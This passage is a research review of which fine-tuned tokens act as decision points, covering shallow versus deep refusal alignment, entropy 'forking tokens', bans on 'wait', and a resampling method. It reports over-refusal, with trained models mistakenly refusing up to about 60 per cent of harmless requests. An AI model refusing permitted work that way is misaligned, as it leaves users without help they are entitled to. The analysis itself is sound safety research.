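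Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, propose instead that the training signal weakens over the course of a response, because later tokens depend on a longer context and influence fewer predictions after them. On harmful requests, they found that the divergence between the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within 20 tokens, so the change was concentrated at the opening but continued past it.

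Even at later positions, the base model gives some tokens a higher probability than the tuned model does, which they take as a sign of incomplete learning. This is weak evidence, because whenever the two distributions differ, some tokens must be more probable under the base model. Most of the tokens they found were punctuation and formatting.

Teaching a model to refuse late in a response should be fairly easy if Lyu and colleagues are right, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is unexpected and gives a strong signal. It should be hard if position itself weakens the signal.

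### Teaching a model to refuse later

Qi and colleagues had in effect already run this test. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse immediately. Otherwise, they placed the refusal after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, producing incoherent text that a human would be unlikely to write. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on its own original responses to ordinary instructions.

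The divergence from the base model rose substantially at later positions in harmful answers. The researchers point out that this alone doesn't show that the model became safer, because divergence doesn't indicate the direction of a change. They therefore tested the model's robustness under eight conditions, and harmful responses became less frequent in all of them. The rate fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent in the least successful case and from 84.3 to 1.0 per cent in the most successful. The model's MMLU score hardly changed.

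The fact that so few examples had this effect is evidence against the idea that late positions are inherently hard to train, and for the explanation that ordinary refusals contain little new information after the opening. However, the model had already learned to refuse, so it may only have had to extend that behaviour to new positions.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with this kind of recovery training. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model returned to refusing in only 47 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the set of requests. It had apparently learned to recover within a certain distance more than a general rule.

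Other training methods affect later parts of a response without such artificial examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order in which a model saw pairs of safe and unsafe responses. They counted a pair as easy if the untrained model's answer already resembled the safe response more than the unsafe one. Training ran in three stages from easy to hard, with the easiest pairs first within each stage. After each stage, the partly trained model became the new reference model for DPO.

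They measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe response, as the logarithm of its probability before training minus the logarithm afterwards. Between positions 20 and 100, the average over three models was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, a typical token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary DPO and about 8,000 times with the curriculum. Both kinds of training changed predictions well beyond the opening, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that DPO leaves later predictions almost unchanged.

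The curriculum doesn't seem to have made the effect deeper in relative terms. Total suppression over the response roughly tripled, while suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose by a factor of 2.7, so the training strengthened suppression more or less throughout the response. Updating the reference point may have contributed to the increase by letting the model move further from where it began. Even so, harmful responses fell from 23.5 to 9.9 per cent on three sets of requests unlike the training data, and the models almost never refused harmless requests. Kumar and colleagues started from models whose safety training had been removed rather than from ordinary base models, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for Llama-2-Chat.

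### Choosing which requests to refuse

The experiment with fixed openings leaves out an essential part of safety training, which is learning to choose an opening that suits the request. A base model forced to begin every response with "I cannot" would also refuse a request for a recipe. A count of shifted tokens reflects the tuned model's choice of opening but not how the model arrived at it.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training base models to refuse: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, training on text that included written reasons for each safety decision, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that includes disguised ones. The second is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused.

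| Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | With written reasons | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

If training only made refusal openings more likely for every request, fewer harmful responses would always come with more mistaken refusals. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, adding written reasons reduced both in all three models, and mistaken refusals nearly disappeared in Gemma. The models trained with written reasons must have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which is a larger change than an increased tendency to begin with "I cannot". The comparison with ORPO is harder to interpret because the number of training prompts differed.

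Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the internal pattern that separates harmful from harmless requests. In Llama and Qwen, this pattern was strongest in the middle-to-late layers after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasons. Different internal computations can therefore produce the same visible refusal.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the choice to comply or refuse explicit. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user intends, then a decision such as "comply" or "refuse", and only then its reply. In one version, reinforcement learning rewards the model when its decision matches the known nature of the conversation. On five tests with multi-turn conversations, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe responses 66.3 per cent of the time when it was only instructed to use this format, and 90.4 per cent after training.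 But mistaken refusals rose from 8.0 to 20.4 per cent on one test of harmless requests.

Given the same instructions, the trained and untrained models diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less during the reply. This pattern differs from Llama-2-Chat's, although most of the change still comes before the reply begins. Fixing the decision as "refuse" led to a safe reply every time, even before training, so one word is still decisive. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision from the format, safety fell more than after any other change they tried. Removing the assessment did much less damage and mainly made the model's choices less precise.

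Two other papers have reasoning models judge a request early. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports high refusal rates for harmful requests, though some mistaken refusals remain. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that its model answered a harmless request containing the word "weed", while another safety-trained model refused it.

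It is less clear that the decision happens in a written assessment. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models that write out their reasoning before answering. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse from its internal state at the first thinking token. The classifier scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That token itself predicted almost nothing, presumably because these models begin their reasoning in much the same way whatever the request.

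A token count would therefore show nothing notable at a position where the outcome is already fairly predictable. To test how settled the outcome was, Ri and colleagues cut the model's thinking short at different points and had it write eight final responses from each. After a fifth of the thinking, the eight responses nearly always agreed. Turning thinking on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of requests. Where the outcome did change, no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

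The written thinking may still matter. Many requests are clear enough to judge immediately, as the paper acknowledges, and even if a prediction is right most of the time, the model may sometimes really reconsider. But the prediction's accuracy suggests that opening words often express a judgement the model has largely formed while reading the request. This also fits the small loss of safety that Ma and colleagues found when they removed the assessment.

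A model's internal state still indicates whether a response is harmful after the opening words. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, the researchers paused responses every 25 tokens, up to 500, and inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A simple classifier using the model's internal state at that marker could tell harmful responses from harmless ones with more than 99.5 per cent accuracy. The internal state at the last ordinary token was less reliable. The classifier using the marker also worked well on a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, even though that model's output often failed to refuse.

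A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, and the experiment doesn't show whether tuning created this information or the base model already had it. However, the marker also changed behaviour. When the researchers let the models continue from it, most of the well-tuned ones went back to refusing more than 95 per cent of the time, without further training. These models can evidently still recognise harm and act on it deep into a response, but they are most likely to refuse at the start of a new turn.

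## Which shifted words are turning points and which are only wording

In mathematics and in refusals, a few shifted tokens can decide the outcome. But not every "However" is a turning point, and neither is every position where the next token is uncertain. Some connectives only link sentences, and the likely next tokens may just be different ways of writing the same thing.

### Uncertain positions

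The best-known case that uncertain tokens are the turning points comes from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They had Qwen3-8B solve AIME problems and calculated the entropy of its next-token predictions at more than a million positions. The entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64 per cent of positions, which means the model was almost certain of the next token. It was above 0.672 at only 20 per cent, about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

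The common tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "unless", "thus", "since" and "because", along with words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. The researchers call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". Entropy alone can't show that a choice affects the answer, but they offer two experiments to support the name.

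The first experiment used one temperature at positions where the model was uncertain (entropy above 0.672) and another at the rest. Lowering the temperature at the uncertain positions hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the uncertain positions gave much better scores than raising it elsewhere, which could make the model write nonsense.

Much of this would happen even if the choices at uncertain positions had no effect on the answer. Suppose a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.999 and a wrong one 0.001. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of an error from one in 1,000 to one in a million, while a temperature of 2 raises it to about 30 in 1,000. The harm from lowering the temperature at uncertain positions is better evidence that those choices matter, although low temperatures also make text repetitive, and that alone could make some answers wrong.

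In the second experiment, they trained Qwen3 base models with DAPO, once on all tokens and once on only the 20 per cent with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts and the average response length in tokens.

| Base model | Trained on | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Length on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | all tokens | 55.8 | 45.6 | 9,037 |
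| | top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 11,842 |
| Qwen3-14B | all tokens | 45.2 | 38.1 | 7,057 |
| | top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 12,060 |
| Qwen3-8B | all tokens | 33.3 | 25.4 | 5,916 |
| | top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 8,120 |

The largest gain was 11.04 points, for the 32B model on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80 per cent of tokens gave much worse results.

Unsurprisingly, the researchers could leave out most of the tokens without doing harm, because the model could learn little from tokens it was already nearly certain to write, whatever their role in the solution. The top 20 per cent is also a very large group. It contains 2,000 tokens in a solution of 10,000, and probably no solution has that many turning points. Even if only one in 20 of these tokens were a turning point and the rest were wording, training on the whole group would still include the turning points.

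This doesn't explain why the larger models improved. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the restricted training led to more exploration, since it kept the models' entropy higher than training on 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the tokens. The responses also became longer, by 71 per cent for the 14B model on AIME 2025, which gave the models more room to check their work. The evidence from outside the Qwen family is limited. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1 per cent of the training problems, so the researchers first had to fine-tune it on 10,000 solutions by Qwen3-32B. Restricted training then did better than ordinary training, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that the researchers find the result less convincing.

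Entropy is still useful for deciding where to look. After RLVR, 86.67 per cent of the positions in the 14B model's top 20 per cent by entropy were also in the base model's top 20 per cent, against the 20 per cent expected by chance. A researcher can therefore find most of the candidates using only the base model. Entropy is not enough for choosing among them, however. Ruan and colleagues found that tokens chosen for their effect on the answer made better training material than an equal number chosen for their entropy.

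### Planning phrases and synonyms

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the tokens that plan a solution from those that carry it out. They assumed that planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", recur in many solutions to different problems. They took every sequence of three to five tokens from a large set of correct solutions, grouped them by meaning, and kept the 20 per cent of groups that appeared in the most solutions. A token counts as planning if it is part of a phrase in one of these groups.

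Most planning tokens were among the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of the tokens in that group were planning tokens. The researchers conclude that many of the others reflect differences in phrasing or calculation that don't change the overall approach.

The figure is low partly because planning tokens are rare. If they made up 3 per cent of a solution, they would fill at most a tenth of the high-entropy group, even if all of them belonged to it. If two-thirds belonged to it, they would make up 6.7 per cent of the group, more than twice what an even spread would give.

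Classifying a phrase as planning also doesn't show whether it affects the answer. The method counts "we can use the fact that" as planning even when the answer doesn't depend on it, and misses a clever substitution that only one problem needs. When Bigelow and colleagues resampled GPT-3.5's solutions, an opening bracket changed the most likely answer, and no list of planning phrases would include a bracket. So the figure of under 10 per cent is good evidence that uncertainty and planning differ, but it isn't an estimate of how many uncertain tokens are forks.

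The same researchers changed GRPO to favour planning tokens. If a token would usually get a learning signal of +1 in a successful attempt and −1 in a failed one, a planning token gets +1.2 or −0.8 instead. Qwen3-4B-Base then scored 31.0 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 24.9 under ordinary GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four of six test scores rose and two fell. A planning phrase that is equally common in successes and failures gets a net signal of +0.4 for each success and failure combined, so the method makes planning phrases more frequent whether or not they help. The higher scores could come from more planning in general rather than better choices at particular moments.

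A comparison in the same paper is more direct evidence against treating uncertainty as valuable in itself. Qwen2.5-7B solved 57.4 per cent of MATH-500 when the researchers rewarded it for being uncertain at every position, compared with 77.6 per cent when they used ordinary GRPO.

A high-entropy token is not always a fork. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, note that a model may give similar probabilities to "company" and "company's", although the choice doesn't affect the answer. To exclude such cases, they take the highest-entropy positions in a response, replace each token with its most likely alternatives, and have the model write several continuations from each alternative. A token counts as a fork if, for any alternative, the share of continuations with a different final answer exceeds a threshold.

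This is a better test than entropy, but it can still produce false forks because it never resamples the original token. Suppose a model is judging whether two figures are the same and answers "same" 60 per cent of the time, whichever word comes next. If the original response answered "different", about 60 per cent of the continuations from any replacement will contradict it, and a word that has no effect on the answer will look decisive. The test also starts from uncertain positions, so it would miss any choice that training has made nearly certain.

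Pang and colleagues applied this method to versions of Qwen3-8B that judge whether two numbers in financial documents refer to the same fact. In a version fine-tuned on written explanations before RLVR, the most frequent forks included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating income". Some of these words state the verdict. In a version trained with RLVR alone, the most frequent forks included "but", "because", "if" and "possible". Even if some of these forks are false positives, the same connective may be a turning point in one model and only wording in another trained from the same base model.

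### How many disagreements change the meaning

Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, had a practical reason to count harmless differences. They wanted a small model to write most of a large model's response, so they needed to know which disagreements they could ignore. Both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and they have 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The labelling took four steps:

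1. The large model wrote responses totalling 7.6 million tokens.
2. The researchers replayed them through the small model and marked each position where its first choice differed.
3. They inserted the small model's token at each of these positions, and the large model continued to the end of the sentence.
4. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the new sentence with the original. It labelled the difference divergent if the meaning, logic or conclusion had changed, and neutral otherwise.

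Writing "Let us" for "Let's" is neutral, for example. The results varied by subject:

| Subject | Positions that differ | Positions that diverge | Share of differences that diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% | 42% |
| Programming | 10.3% | 4.7% | 46% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% | 48% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% | 46% |

By this test, slightly more than half of the disagreements were only about wording. The proportion is similar in all three subjects, even though the models disagreed three times as often in question answering as in mathematics. This proportion doesn't show what share of the tokens shifted by tuning are only wording, because neither model is the base version of the other.

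The judge also bases its label on only one sentence, so it can err in both directions. It may pass a harmless-looking synonym that changes a later step, or flag a token that changes the sentence but not the answer. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the large model writes that 9999² is hard and turns to rewriting it, whereas the small model's token leads straight to a value. The judge labels the difference divergent, but if the value is right, both routes should give the same answer.

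Fu and colleagues checked the labels against final answers on 17 AIME problems that the large model had solved. When the large model supplied only the tokens at divergent positions and the small model supplied the rest, the two together solved 16. (The paper gives 3 per cent as the small model's share of the tokens, but this must be the large model's share.) The result supports the neutral labels, since using the small model's wording at neutral positions lost at most one answer. It doesn't test the divergent labels, because the large model wrote all of those tokens and some of them may have been unnecessary.

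The small model's average entropy was 3.8 times as high at divergent positions as at all others. This doesn't show that entropy can separate divergent differences from neutral ones, because "all others" includes the 89 per cent of positions where the models agree. Divergent and neutral differences could have much the same entropy.

### Experiments that ban "wait"

If "Wait" is a turning point, preventing a model from writing it should make the model perform worse. Two papers from June 2025 tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

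In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) suppressed 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however", "alternatively", "maybe", "check" and "again". They set the scores of these words and their variants so low that the model would almost never choose them. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after this change for three models trained with reinforcement learning.

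| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Change in length on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | −14% |

Each AIME figure comes from five attempts at 30 problems, so changes of two or three points could easily be chance, but a large loss would have been visible and there was none. The long reasoning itself clearly matters, because prompting the models to skip it cut QwQ-32B's score on AIME 2025 to 40 per cent and Qwen3-32B's to 20 per cent.

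The ban did more harm to three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on a stronger model's output. They lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on these words and models trained with reinforcement learning don't. But Qwen3-32B, which they used for comparison, is also larger, so size could explain the difference. And Kimi-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, was trained with reinforcement learning, yet its score on one test fell from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent with the ban.

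In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose which words to test by estimating how much the model's internal state at each step had in common with its representation of the correct answer. This measure rose sharply at 0.5 to 5 per cent of steps, often at words such as "So", "Let", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". Banning these words significantly lowered mathematics scores, while banning the same number of other tokens had little effect.

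The control is weaker than it looks because "So" and "Let" are among the most common words in a written solution. If the researchers drew the other tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, most of them would rarely appear, so banning them would change little. A fair control would ban equally common words.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Most of Qian and colleagues' models were distilled, and Wang, Feng and colleagues also found losses in distilled models. The word lists differ too. Both contain "wait", "hmm", "but", "maybe" and "now", but Qian and colleagues' list also includes "So", "Let", "Since", "If" and "Then", which begin ordinary steps of a calculation. A model without those words has to rephrase much of its working, even when it isn't reconsidering anything.

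A ban also doesn't stop a model from expressing the same thought in other words. Qian and colleagues noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait", and that scores sometimes recovered as they banned more tokens. In an example from Wang, Feng and colleagues, Qwen3-32B under the ban still discarded a false root and checked its solution in both equations. Such experiments show whether a model needs a particular word, not whether the choice at that position affects the answer. If "Wait" and "Let me make sure" lead to the same check, the difference between them is only wording, but the decision to check may still be a turning point. Zhang and colleagues ran the reverse experiment and found that forcing a base model to write "Wait" lowered its accuracy, which fits this reading.

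### The shifted words depend on the training

A list of decisive words from one model may not apply to another, because different kinds of training shift different words. In *The Imitation Game*, where the training problems were stories derived from programming contests, GRPO shifted 0.2 per cent of tokens, against 5.5 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. The most prominent shifted words after supervised fine-tuning included "requested", "allowed", "sequence", "algorithm" and "grid", while those after GRPO included "count", "sum", "configuration", "operation" and "determined". Connectives don't stand out in either list.

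The researchers think that supervised fine-tuning taught the model the style of the training text as well as the task, while GRPO made targeted changes to its calculations. The scores are consistent with this. Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score rose from 64.2 to 65.0 per cent with supervised fine-tuning and to 69.0 per cent with GRPO. But the researchers didn't test whether replacing any of the shifted words changed the answers. "Count" and "sum" may be prominent simply because the problems involve counting and adding.

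Their "base" models had also already been instruction-tuned. If that earlier training had made "However" more likely, the word would be equally likely in both versions and count as unshifted. This could be one reason connectives are less prominent here than in Lin and colleagues' lists, which came from comparisons with true base models.

### A procedure for testing a pair of models

These experiments suggest how to find out whether the shifted words in a particular pair of models are turning points:

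1. Find the shifts. Replay the tuned model's responses through the base model, and record the divergence at each position as well as the base rank, because a rank cut-off misses large changes among likely tokens.
2. Resample both options. Put the tuned model's token and the base model's preferred token at the same position, and have one model finish the response many times from each.
3. Compare the outcome distributions, using a definition of the outcome fixed in advance.
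4. Add two controls: replacements at random positions, and a synonym in place of the tuned model's token.
5. Report the effect for several budgets, meaning the number of tokens replaced per response.
6. State the cost in generated tokens.

In an invented example, a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the desired reply is no. The tuned model starts with "Many people believe that cracking your knuckles damages the joints." and then writes "However". For simplicity, suppose only four tokens are possible where the model writes "However".

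| Next token | Base model | Tuned model | Replies that say no, if the base model continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.12 | 50% |
| But | 0.25 | 0.10 | 88% |
| It | 0.21 | 0.08 | 50% |
| However | 0.04 | 0.70 | 90% |

"However" ranks fourth in the base model's predictions, so it counts as shifted. With 200 continuations from each token, the gap between "However" and "The" is 40 points (95 per cent interval about 32 to 48), which makes this position a turning point for the base model.

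"But" serves as the synonym control. It leads to the right answer almost as often as "However", so the exact word hardly matters. What matters is that the reply turns against the popular belief. The synonym also affects the estimate of what tuning did. Multiplying the rise in the probability of "However", 0.66, by the 40-point gap gives 26 points. But some of that probability came from "But", which would usually have led to the same answer. Counting all four tokens, the change is

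$$0.66 \times 0.90 - 0.15 \times 0.88 - 0.38 \times 0.50 - 0.13 \times 0.50 = 0.207$$

or about 21 points. If all of the probability had come from "But", the change would have been 0.66 × 0.02, or 1.3 points. "However" would have gained just as much probability, but the shift would have been only a matter of wording.

For the other control, the researchers put the base model's second choice at 20 random positions in the reply, one at a time. The share of correct answers changed by 3 points on average and by 7 at most, about what chance would produce with 200 continuations. The 40-point gap is therefore not just the effect of changing any word.

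Researchers should also repeat the test with the tuned model finishing the replies. Suppose the answer is no in 96 per cent of replies after "However" and 93 per cent after "The". The tuned model would then nearly always correct the popular belief within a sentence or two, whichever word it continued from. The word is decisive when the base model continues but hardly matters when the tuned model does, so reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

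A single position can't show how much of the overall change depends on such words, so the researchers have the base model answer 100 similar questions. They replace its token at the first few positions where the two models clearly diverge. The table gives the percentage of correct replies, which is 86 for the tuned model alone.

| Tokens replaced per reply | With the tuned model's tokens | With synonyms of those tokens | With the tuned model's tokens at random positions |
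|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 1 | 68 | 67 | 55 |
| 3 | 76 | 74 | 57 |
| 10 | 84 | 80 | 60 |

One token per reply accounts for 13 points of the 31-point gain. Synonyms produce nearly the same gain, so most of it comes from the direction the replies take and little from the exact words. If the synonyms had left the score near 55, the exact words would have been essential. Small token budgets are the most informative, as in the token exchanges on mathematics problems. Some tokens, such as digits, have no synonyms, and the researchers would have to report those separately.

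If a continuation averages 250 tokens, testing four options at one position with 200 continuations per option from each of two models takes 400,000 tokens. A reply with 15 shifted positions would take 6 million, and 100 such replies would take 600 million. A first pass over the same replies, with 30 base-model continuations for each of two options per position, would need only 22.5 million. However, a difference measured with 30 continuations per option can have a standard error of 13 percentage points, so some positions will look decisive by chance, and researchers need fresh samples for every position they intend to report.

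Stopping at the end of the sentence, as Fu and colleagues did, takes far less compute. They labelled their 7.6 million tokens in about 2.3 days on eight GPUs, but did not learn how most of the responses would have ended. In a reasoning model's 10,000-token solution, the full test at a single position halfway through would take 8 million tokens, so researchers can realistically test only a sample of the shifts. They should draw that sample at random, because picking the words that look like turning points would exaggerate how common turning points are.
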